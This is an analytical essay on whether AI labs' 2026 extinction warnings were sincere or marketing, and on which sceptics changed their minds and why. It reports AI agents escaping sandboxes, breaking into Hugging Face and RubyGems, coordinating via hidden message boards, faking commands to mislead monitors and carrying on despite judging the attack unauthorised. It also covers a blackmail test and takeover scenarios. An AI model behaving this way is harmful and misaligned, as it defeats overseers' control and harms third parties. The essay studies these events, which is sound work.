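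OpenAI and Anthropic have both rapidly increased their direct lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, nearly double its earlier spending, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple. The Norwegian site digi.no reported these Financial Times figures in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, adding that AI companies were trying to limit regulation as well as to shape rules on data centres and advanced models. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that spending by the major AI companies jumped again in the third quarter, when regulation looked more likely. Meta, whose leaders have warned much less about extinction, spent $5.9 million in that quarter, the most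 of any big technology company. Spending totals alone can't show whether the labs' warnings are a form of marketing, because a company can lobby for a rule or against it.

The content of the rules is a better test of the charge that labs seek regulation to hold back competitors. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have left most small companies alone, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, so the charge fits them poorly. It fits Anthropic better, because the evaluators, audits and speed limits Amodei wants would burden any newcomer trying to reach the frontier as well as Anthropic itself, and Anthropic has commercial reason to fear such newcomers.

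The accusation can also serve the people who make it. The LessWrong essay *reverse regulatory capture* describes a tactic in which companies that dislike a rule attack it as a gift to big business. After Coxon's resignation, Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the idea that safety warnings are a corporate plot. Trump's adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Both sides have financial interests, so pointing out the other side's does little to settle the argument.

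### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that talk of extinction is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talk of data centres, surveillance or war. She told the Associated Press in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that militaries already use AI to kill people. This charge depends on attention being limited, because newspapers have limited space and legislators limited time, and a company may prefer that they devote both to a disaster that hasn't happened.

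If that is right, reading about extinction should make people care less about present harms. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

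One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

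The extinction headlines raised concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller rise was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. Respondents considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

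One result does suggest that reading about extinction may distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). But the third and largest experiment found a small, insignificant rise of 0.11 on the same measure, so the drop may well have been chance.

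These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the charge, but weaker evidence against Shoker's. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but an editor has to leave some stories off the front page. Reading five headlines in one sitting also differs from following months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, accepts the finding about individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention unresolved.

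Critics also have to show cause and effect at the level of institutions. They often argue that talk of extinction brings hype and investment, which crowd out concern for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and rapid development then made people worry about extinction. They also point out that AI companies' own communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. Shoker's list of neglected subjects includes hacking by AI systems, but Amodei made the attack on Hugging Face one of his two main reasons for slowing down. The charge of neglect is stronger for data centres and military use, which received little attention in the September essays.

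### Do warnings shift the blame?

The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks that stories about "rogue" agents "escaping" hide a greater threat, the companies themselves. A sentence such as "AI could kill us all" mentions neither a company nor the people who decided to build the system, remove its safeguards and connect it to a network. The review of anthropomorphism makes the related point that organisations may overstate an AI system's independence and so obscure the human decisions around it.

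The labs' accounts of what went wrong mostly don't blame the model, which is some evidence that their warnings aren't marketing. OpenAI acknowledged lapses in its own safeguards and monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic judged its own break-ins to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which puts more of the blame on people than on Claude. Meta blamed the partner running its evaluation.

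The marketing charge is more convincing on legal responsibility. A company that accepts blame for what its systems do should be willing to be sued over it, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have allowed such lawsuits. Anthropic favoured the bill only after legislators amended it. Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only in the passive voice, which makes it easy to leave out who would cause it.

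### Scott Alexander's reply

On 15 October the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called the charges of advertising, distraction and shutting out rivals all "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

He argues first that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, along with Hinton, Bengio and people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, and Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. LeCun, the one sceptic among the three "godfathers" of deep learning, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

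Outsiders' fears are a good answer to anyone who thinks the labs invented the worry, but they don't address Serazio's argument, which grants that the worry is sincere. They also can't explain why a company publicises its own fears, or when. People who issue warnings while still working at a lab have more at stake than those who left. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading.

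Alexander next argues that the labs' leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the risk from superintelligence; the transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would slip, and that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO.

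This closely resembles what Amodei proposed in September 2026, which makes it very unlikely that he invented his concern to sell shares. The same history is less flattering to OpenAI. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, the company's president, did not see how a coalition would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money. Nine years later Brockman joined Altman in proposing that labs agree on limits. He may have changed his mind, but Alexander's argument from old beliefs doesn't show that his concern is sincere.

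The early date of a warning doesn't show whether it came from belief or business interest either, since someone can sincerely hold a view for a decade and also find it very convenient. Seymour points out that fear of what a rival might build was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. He thinks the risk became the justification for building the technology, on the grounds that worse people will build it if conscientious people don't.

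Finally, Alexander argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". This has some merit, since a company that tells the public its product could kill everyone may get that product banned, and Senator Sanders used the labs' own statements to argue for a ban. Warnings could also lead to the government stake that some investors fear. But the argument counts only against a deliberate scheme, which Serazio and Korosec don't allege, and a warning can help a company even if nobody intended it to. Companies also sometimes do things that turn out to be foolish, so the argument doesn't rule out a scheme either.

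Even if Alexander is right about motives, the warnings could be honest and still be wrong. Someone can also honestly believe in a danger and keep adding to it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Alexander, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he thinks it natural to be horrified that people who believe AI could soon destroy the world are building it at full speed. Wennerberg also takes the warnings to be sincere, and suggests that many people don't believe them because most people who expected an apocalypse would not respond by becoming a safety lead at an AI lab.

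### Why acts count for more than words

A costly act, such as holding back a product a company could sell, can be better evidence of danger than a warning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the company is twice as likely to issue a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, a warning raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5 per cent. If it is six times as likely to hold back the product when the danger is real, doing so would instead raise the odds to 6 to 19, or 24 per cent.

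These numbers are only an illustration. The strength of the evidence depends on how surprising it would be if there were no danger. A company might issue a warning for any of the reasons its critics suggest, but it has fewer reasons to give up money.

Repeated warnings from the same company add little evidence. Someone who treated five of them as independent would double the odds five times, from 1 to 19 to 32 to 19, and become about 63 per cent confident. But a company that has issued one warning will probably issue another whether or not it has learned anything new. Warnings from different labs are not fully independent either, since Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Coxon trained models at both. METR and Redwood Research staff examined the agents' records themselves when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, so their investigation is stronger evidence than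 another essay by a chief executive.

A warning in a prospectus is stronger evidence of a company's sincerity than its ordinary public statements, but weaker than its actions. The State of AI, a website, observes that Anthropic risked little by talking about extinction until it had to address the subject in a securities filing that its officers and directors sign. Even there, a warning carries fairly little risk, because it also helps protect the company from lawsuits.

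The labs have also made commercial sacrifices. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April, although its own policy did not require this. Anthropic gave up revenue, but the restricted release brought a great deal of publicity and put the model in the hands of some very large companies, so the sacrifice was smaller than it looked. The decision is also evidence about hacking rather than extinction. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning after July bears more directly on loss of control. But it followed a public embarrassment, and an OpenAI spokesperson cited a recent pause in training when the Associated Press asked what the company stood to gain from its warnings. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

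Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. He also thought it unclear what employee-like access for outside evaluators would mean. Anthropic partly answered him in October by giving METR staff that kind of access, but it has not answered the rest of his criticism. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. A few weeks after Anthropic filed the prospectus, Amodei called for a law that would stop AI development short of full recursive self-improvement.

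## Which sceptics changed their minds, and what moved them?

Several people who had doubted AI doom, including a historian, an economics writer and a programmer, wrote in 2026 that they now took it much more seriously. Part of the argument in the best-known sceptical essay was also withdrawn by its authors, who kept the rest. Most of these people explained what had moved them, which helps to show how much the labs' own warnings influenced them.

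### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised

In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a tool people can control and that it will change society over decades. After the summer's break-ins, they reconsidered that view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) and admitted three mistakes.

They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. Their original argument was reassuring largely because adoption is slow, and organisations that take years to adopt a technology have time to find its faults. But slow adoption does not protect against agents that break into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

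Kapoor and Narayanan had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The computer-security methods they recommended in 2025 work only if developers use them. They think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately.

The last mistake was to underplay "jaggedness", the tendency of AI systems to be much better at some tasks than at others. As a result, they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. They now consider it plausible that AI agents will give attackers an advantage over defenders, and they want urgent action although the evidence is not yet conclusive. Hacking particularly worries them because agents can do it by themselves. Their earlier argument also applies less well to hacking, because attackers do not have to wait for cautious organisations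 to adopt AI.

They did not accept the case for doom. They reject the assumption, which they attribute to the AI safety community, that an agent outside its developer's control is inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. They see the summer's incidents mainly as a security problem, and still expect controlling agents to work better than trying to give them the right values.

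Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, that AI becomes dangerous gradually, so people see small failures before large ones and have time to respond. The rogue agents became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies.

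Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and doubted that there would be another warning as clear, because later groups of agents could hide their tracks better and companies could cover up problems. The record so far gives both sides some support. People did catch the agents, but OpenAI had missed earlier signs, and two organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed. The continuity hypothesis is also hard to test against incidents like these, because undetected failures can't be counted.

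How much of the original thesis survives depends on how one defines it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that its core was a causal account of how AI affects society, and that the specific effects they predicted were not essential to it. By that standard, misjudging the speed of progress in hacking is an error of detail. The admission about development is more serious, because they had argued that risks arise when people deploy AI, whereas "AI 2027" had placed the decisive events inside a single company. The summer's incidents were far smaller than anything in that story, but they also began inside the labs.

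Narayanan and Kapoor's admissions carry some weight because they had reasons not to make them. By September 2025 they had renamed their newsletter after the thesis and were expanding it into a book for publication in 2027. But nobody can say whether, or how far, their estimate of doom has moved, because their Knight First Amendment Institute essay described what they saw as the median outcome and didn't try to give probabilities.

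### Bregman and the forecasters

The historian Rutger Bregman changed his mind much more completely. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) recalls agreeing with critics who called AI a con. When he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI, he thought, "what a waste of talent." By November 2026 he believed the world was heading for a point where AI systems would improve one another until no human could understand or control them.

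His main argument is that the sceptics he trusted had been bad at predicting AI and the people he dismissed had been good at it. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and found all but one wrong. In 2025, for example, Zitron wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for Gemini was so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive. A year later Gemini had 750 million. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks by themselves, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

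This is a good reason to stop relying on Zitron but a weaker reason to expect doom, because Bregman compares one of the least successful forecasters on one side with one of the most successful on the other. Narayanan and Kapoor had judged Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts to be mostly wrong about society, however accurate they were about the technology. And nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Bregman credits the people he once thought crazy only with being right about AI's capabilities.

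The argument from forecasting records was circulating before the summer. In May, Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, published a piece titled *The AI people have been right a lot*. He works for a foundation that funds AI safety research, so he has more of a stake in that conclusion than Bregman does.

Bregman also cites recent advances in AI. OpenAI had published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, wrote that the shock had left him paralysed. METR then investigated research inside Anthropic and, according to Bregman, found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up coming from AI. By Anthropic's own figures, AI led 1 per cent of the company's AI research tasks in March and 26 per cent in August.

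These findings bear directly on recursive self-improvement and go beyond what Anthropic had reported in April. But they can't be what first changed Bregman's mind. He was already warning about existential risks from AI in a BBC lecture that the Canadian radio programme Ideas broadcast on 27 January 2026 (*Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish*, 2026). The results in mathematics and METR's report came months later, so they can only have made him more certain or more alarmed.

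Results in mathematics also affected the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Tabarrok (2026) quotes at length in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson describes his position as the conservative, sceptical one of 2006, honestly updated for late 2026. He imagined sending the past few weeks' news back 20 years and thought it would plainly have looked like the beginning of the Singularity, the point at which AI starts to transform the world faster than people can follow. He no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. In the passage Tabarrok quotes, he speaks of "terrors" as well as wonders but gives no probability of extinction, so he has mainly changed his mind about what AI can do.

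### An economics writer and coding agents

Noah Smith, who writes a popular economics blog, set out his earlier view clearly in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Smith, 2023). He went through the ways humanity might die, such as nuclear war, biological weapons and killer robots, and argued that language models offered no plausible route to any of them because they could only talk. A terrorist might learn something about weapons from a chatbot, he argued, but could have found the same information with a search engine.

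By early 2026 Smith thought he had missed something obvious. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he explains that code is also a language, so a system that only produces text can write programs and run them. After seeing AI agents do this, he began to worry that someone could order them to design deadly viruses and then get automated laboratories to produce the viruses. He admitted that he was not an expert in biology and did not know whether this was possible.

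Smith gave figures for the change in an interview with Liron Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. In December 2025 he had put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent, and he thought he might have put the risk of civilisation collapsing at 1 per cent. He now gave about 10 per cent for extinction or collapse caused by people using obedient AI agents. The tenfold rise in the title fits the earlier figure for collapse. He had barely changed his view of superintelligence, which he still thought very unlikely to kill everyone.

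Smith's 10 per cent is a rough estimate. He questioned several AI models, whose estimates started at 1.5 per cent, and says he "badgered" them until they reached 10. He also looked at a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered around zero and around 10 per cent, and decided that people should act as if the second group were right.

A change this large also raises a question about the earlier estimate, which should have allowed for evidence that might arrive later. Someone who puts a risk at 1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance of later moving to 10 per cent, because a one-in-ten chance of believing 10 per cent accounts for the whole 1 per cent. So either coding agents were a real surprise or Smith's first figure was too low. He calls his failure to foresee them "a big miss". In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith had similarly recommended that anyone who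 went from 0.1 to 10 per cent within a year "just say 'oops'" and move on.

Smith also told Shapira that seeing AI agents go off track lowers his estimate, because an unreliable agent is less useful to someone who wants to kill millions, and its failures give society a warning before anything worse happens. He said this before the summer's break-ins, which seem not to have changed his main fear. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, from September, Smith (2026) wanted to make the remaining sceptics "properly scared". On 4 December, in Smith and Naam (2026), *AI biosecurity*, he still called the use of AI to make biological weapons the most pressing issue facing humanity.

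Smith told Shapira that another economist, Chad Jones, had expected the best and worst effects of AI to arrive together but now expected the bad ones first. This is Smith's account of a conversation, so it is weaker evidence than a statement written by Jones.

### People whom the incidents moved

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, by an employee of an AI safety organisation, is the clearest case of someone changing their mind because of the attack on Hugging Face. The writer had put P(doom) at 5 to 15 per cent while privately doubting that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible in the next few years, and had laughed at the idea that a model might try to escape during a laboratory test. After the attack, the writer thought a serious loss of control was the default outcome unless society responded.

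OpenAI's conduct mattered almost as much to this author as the agents' behaviour. The author accuses the company of covering things up until others forced it to disclose them. They already thought that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, and the incident made them much more confident of it. Another reader replied that they had felt the same split between what they thought and what they felt, but that METR's report on Anthropic had ended it.

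This case also shows that a P(doom) figure may be a poor guide to what someone really expects. Judging by their estimate of 5 to 15 per cent, the author was never much of a sceptic, but they said the estimate was based on "vibes".

The incidents were one of several reasons Fernando Borretti, a programmer, changed his mind. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) says he used to expect alignment to be an ordinary engineering problem. Early language models seemed very human and could discuss morality well, and their failures were small. Then developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, which Borretti thinks has made models more capable but harder to understand and more likely to pursue rewards in unintended ways, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. He cites the investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example.

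He also used to assume that people would want to stay in control of AI, but he gradually lost confidence in this as he watched the people around him. He read an article against using language models in mathematics and judged that a language model had written it. He saw a professor defend using AI to write academic papers, and he noticed programmers giving up the careful thinking that their work used to demand. He argues that if people treat today's flawed chatbots as oracles, they may willingly hand power to better ones.

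That would be doom in the sense of a permanent loss of human control, even if nobody died and no machine rebelled. Borretti had also stopped assuming that people would keep a place in the economy. Workers who can shut down factories or transport have some power over their government, and he fears they would lose it once machines did all the work. His evidence about people's habits is anecdotal, and much of it comes from the software industry, which has adopted AI faster than most industries.

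Some people who had worried about AI for years became more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, and joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce it. Christiano was hardly a sceptic, since he had co-written an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016, but he had been one of the more optimistic people working on the problem.

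### Was there movement on the political left?

On 14 September The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, published Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, although many writers on the left have treated talk of extinction as a distraction or a sales pitch. David Futrelle compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can expect more. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins of their own. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry. The researchers who uncovered that attack said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

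Futrelle also believes Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger when they say that people at the labs fear extinction. But the article doesn't establish that Futrelle ever held a different view, so it can't count as a change of mind. It does show that a left-wing magazine was willing to publish the case for alarm.

In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, published earlier in the year, the labour journalist Hamilton Nolan accuses Anthropic of stealing his book to train its models and making Amodei a billionaire. But he argues that his anger about this has no bearing on what people should reasonably fear from AI, a distinction that critics of the industry often don't make. The article doesn't record his earlier view either. Together the two articles show that people can be hostile to AI companies and still take their warnings seriously, but they are little evidence of how many people on the left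 have changed their minds. In the same year Jacobin, another left-wing magazine, published an article by Richard Seymour attacking the warnings as a sales pitch.

### How often was a lab's statement decisive?

Six of these cases include both a change of view, whole or partial, and reasons for it. The table sorts the main reasons.

| Case | Lab statements | Incidents | Capability results | Failed sceptical forecasts |
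|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | – | Main reason | Progress in hacking | Their own |
| Bregman | Anthropic's research figures | – | Mathematics and AI research | Main reason |
| Aaronson, quoted by Tabarrok | – | – | Main reason | – |
| Smith | – | Lowered his estimate | Main reason: coding agents | His own, from 2023 |
| Borretti | – | One of several reasons | Effects of reinforcement learning | – |
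| *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* | – | Main reason | Supporting reason | – |

None of the six sceptics gives a lab's warning as the decisive reason for changing their mind. All six mention capability results, though these led them to different fears. Failed forecasts are hard to separate from the other reasons, because new AI abilities or incidents showed that the forecasts had failed. Borretti's observations about how readily people defer to AI don't fit any of the four columns.

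Information from the labs influenced these sceptics much more than the labs' warnings did. Four of the six relied on evidence that a lab had released or allowed others to collect. Kapoor and Narayanan, Borretti and the safety worker all relied on the Hugging Face attack, and much of what they knew about it came from OpenAI or from investigators whom OpenAI had let in. Bregman relied on a figure that Anthropic had published and on METR's investigation inside the company.

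But people don't always know what changed their minds, and may not want to admit it. Someone who had dismissed the labs' warnings as marketing might find it awkward to credit one of those warnings later. Smith first explained a gloomy post by saying that his rabbit had been ill, then gave more serious reasons. The September warnings may also have led some people to look at evidence they would otherwise have ignored. They can't have started the change in Smith or Bregman, whose views had both shifted by early 2026.

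### Who publishes a change of mind

Six cases can show which reasons persuaded some people, but not how many sceptics have changed their minds. People are more likely to write about their views when those views have changed, and audiences reward a conversion. Shapira introduced Smith's new estimate as "breaking news" because prominent thinkers so rarely make such a large change.

The six are also unusual in that most write for a living or keep a blog, and several follow AI closely. None holds public office. The closest case among officials is President Trump, who called the danger of extinction a hoax in September and accepted the idea of guardrails in November, but did not say he had come to believe in the danger.

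A collection of people who became more alarmed also leaves out anyone who became less alarmed. *My AI vibes are shifting* describes how its author grew less worried over a couple of years and lowered P(doom) from about 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. The author still considered AI a very serious issue, and warned that the post had taken about half an hour to write.

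## Which sceptics were not persuaded, and why?

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and other sceptics followed the break-ins and warnings of 2026 and still do not expect AI to wipe out humanity. Their reasons differ. Some think the break-ins proved only that the labs are careless, while others doubt that any machine could kill everyone even if it tried. Several distrust the people who gave the warnings, or the journalists who passed them on.

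### Were the break-ins just bad security?

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun told Fortune that OpenAI's agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" during the break-ins and that the sandboxes meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks the incidents were entirely preventable and that many labs don't understand cybersecurity.

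The record supports much of this. OpenAI had not run its usual monitors on the tests. When outside testers tried Claude Mythos Preview on an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox, it found no new way to escape.

*AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) takes a similar view of another case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Korman calls the danger mundane and argues that the labs make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. But bad security isn't necessarily reassuring. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint as LeCun that week, and gave it as a main reason AI might do great harm to the world.

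Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, separates chatbots from agents. In an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite. Agents can act, so he takes their risks seriously, but as matters of cybersecurity and product liability. He calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. That answers the story in which machines wake up and resent us, but the argument for doom doesn't require machines to feel anything.

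The philosopher Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, think the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because the system would have to be clever enough to outwit everyone yet carry out a command so literally that it ruins the world. A chess engine can behave like this because its goal never changes and every position it meets is a legal one. Archer (2026) argues in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that general intelligence in the real world includes noticing that events have made a plan absurd and rethinking it. He and Suhendra describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has begun and cannot question it. On this view, a model that blackmails an employee in a test, or breaks into Hugging Face, has reached the limits of its intelligence.

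The agents' records only partly fit this view, since some of OpenAI's agents did question whether the attack was authorised. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these doubts were just more plot, but then it is hard to see what a model could write that would count as real reflection. A system can also break into computers without reflecting, and Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems pose risks.

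Ajeya Cotra of METR has given the most detailed reply to the view that the Hugging Face attack was only a case of bad security. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong before she helped investigate it. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had got out of their sandboxes separately, and that reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled. She and her colleagues instead found several message boards, and messages in at least two places on the open internet.

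Cotra was also surprised by how much the agents did for one another. The group's projects often required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. Agents pressed one another to accept these sacrifices, and several that volunteered ended their runs early. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another in the background. The fakes she saw were small, fairly obvious tests. She found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting its records afterwards, but the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July.

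A leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack or why some faked their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, so LeCun's description is right only if the whole request was "pass this test". The gap between what developers reward and what they want is central to the argument for doom. OpenAI blamed both misalignment in training and gaps in its safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, still thought the company was wrongly treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

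LeCun's explanation also fits poorly with his earlier reassurances that competent developers would add safeguards and would not build what they could not make safe. He now says that leading labs can't build a decent sandbox. Building one is also getting harder as models such as GPT-6 Astra get better at breaking into well-defended systems.

Cotra's conclusion that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover goes further than her evidence. She was comparing it with the cheating known six months earlier, but nobody has a way to measure how far that cheating was from a takeover. The agents were still trying to pass a test, and an AI trying to take over would have to do many things these agents never attempted. Her findings do make it much harder to describe the attack as a few programs accidentally getting into an unsecured system.

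### Could a machine kill everyone?

Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* in response to a television interview in which Jacob Coxon suggested that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus argues that even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being. He expects superintelligence eventually, but doesn't believe that machines want to take over now or will soon. He says he has never seen anyone from the doomer camp explain with nuance how everyone would die. He considers the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far, but finds it weak.

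Pinker is not persuaded by a more detailed story either. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the darker ending of "AI 2027" under the heading "Really? Really?" In that ending, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and lets them spread silently until almost everyone is infected. It then triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

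A better argument than incredulity is that each added detail makes a story less likely, even though it also makes the story more vivid. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Readers who find "AI 2027" convincing because it is so specific may be making a mistake.

The same arithmetic can also mislead a sceptic, because the risk of extinction is the combined risk of every route to it. Twenty independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each would give a total of about 18 per cent, even though a sceptic could reasonably dismiss each one on its own. The total would probably be lower in practice, because the routes are not fully independent. They all face some of the same obstacles, such as the difficulty of reaching people on remote islands, and if one of those obstacles holds,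 it may block most of the routes at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to predict the route to extinction that sceptics ask for. They compare the situation to chess, where the weaker player can foresee the defeat but not the moves, and they offer their story of an escaped model only as an illustration.

The chess comparison is useful but limited, because chess players start with equal pieces. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player, and humans would start with nearly all the pieces, including the armies, power stations and chip factories. The chess example can't settle how far intelligence could make up for an AI's disadvantage, because that depends on the physical world. The disadvantage may also shrink if people hand control of those things to AI, as companies and governments already do in small ways.

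Checkmate is also closer to losing control than to extinction. A machine could win in the sense that matters to Yudkowsky and Soares without killing the last survivors, at least at first. Marcus asks how AI could bring about "the complete annihilation of the human species", which is the most demanding version of doom. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect people to lose control of their future permanently. His title also refers only to 2030, while Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent covered a decade.

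Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, doubts that a superintelligence would want to kill us. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. If he is wrong, he expects people to fight back with many tools, including other AI systems on their side.

MIRI's reply to Melanie Mitchell, that a system can understand human values without holding them, also applies to Franzen's first claim. The Hugging Face attack offers a little evidence on both. Some agents thought the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, so understanding a rule didn't make them follow it. A few tried to protect private data, which is roughly what Franzen hopes for, but the attackers far outnumbered them. These agents were all OpenAI's, however, and systems from rival companies might not cooperate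 so readily.

### Do lab staff know enough about the world?

Marcus accepts that people at the labs are afraid. He defended Coxon against false claims about the researcher's career, and thinks Coxon's account is valuable as evidence of opinion inside OpenAI and Anthropic. But he sees little reason to think that people who train models have broad expertise in how the world works. He thinks doomers know nothing about war, although they are in effect imagining a war between humans and machines.

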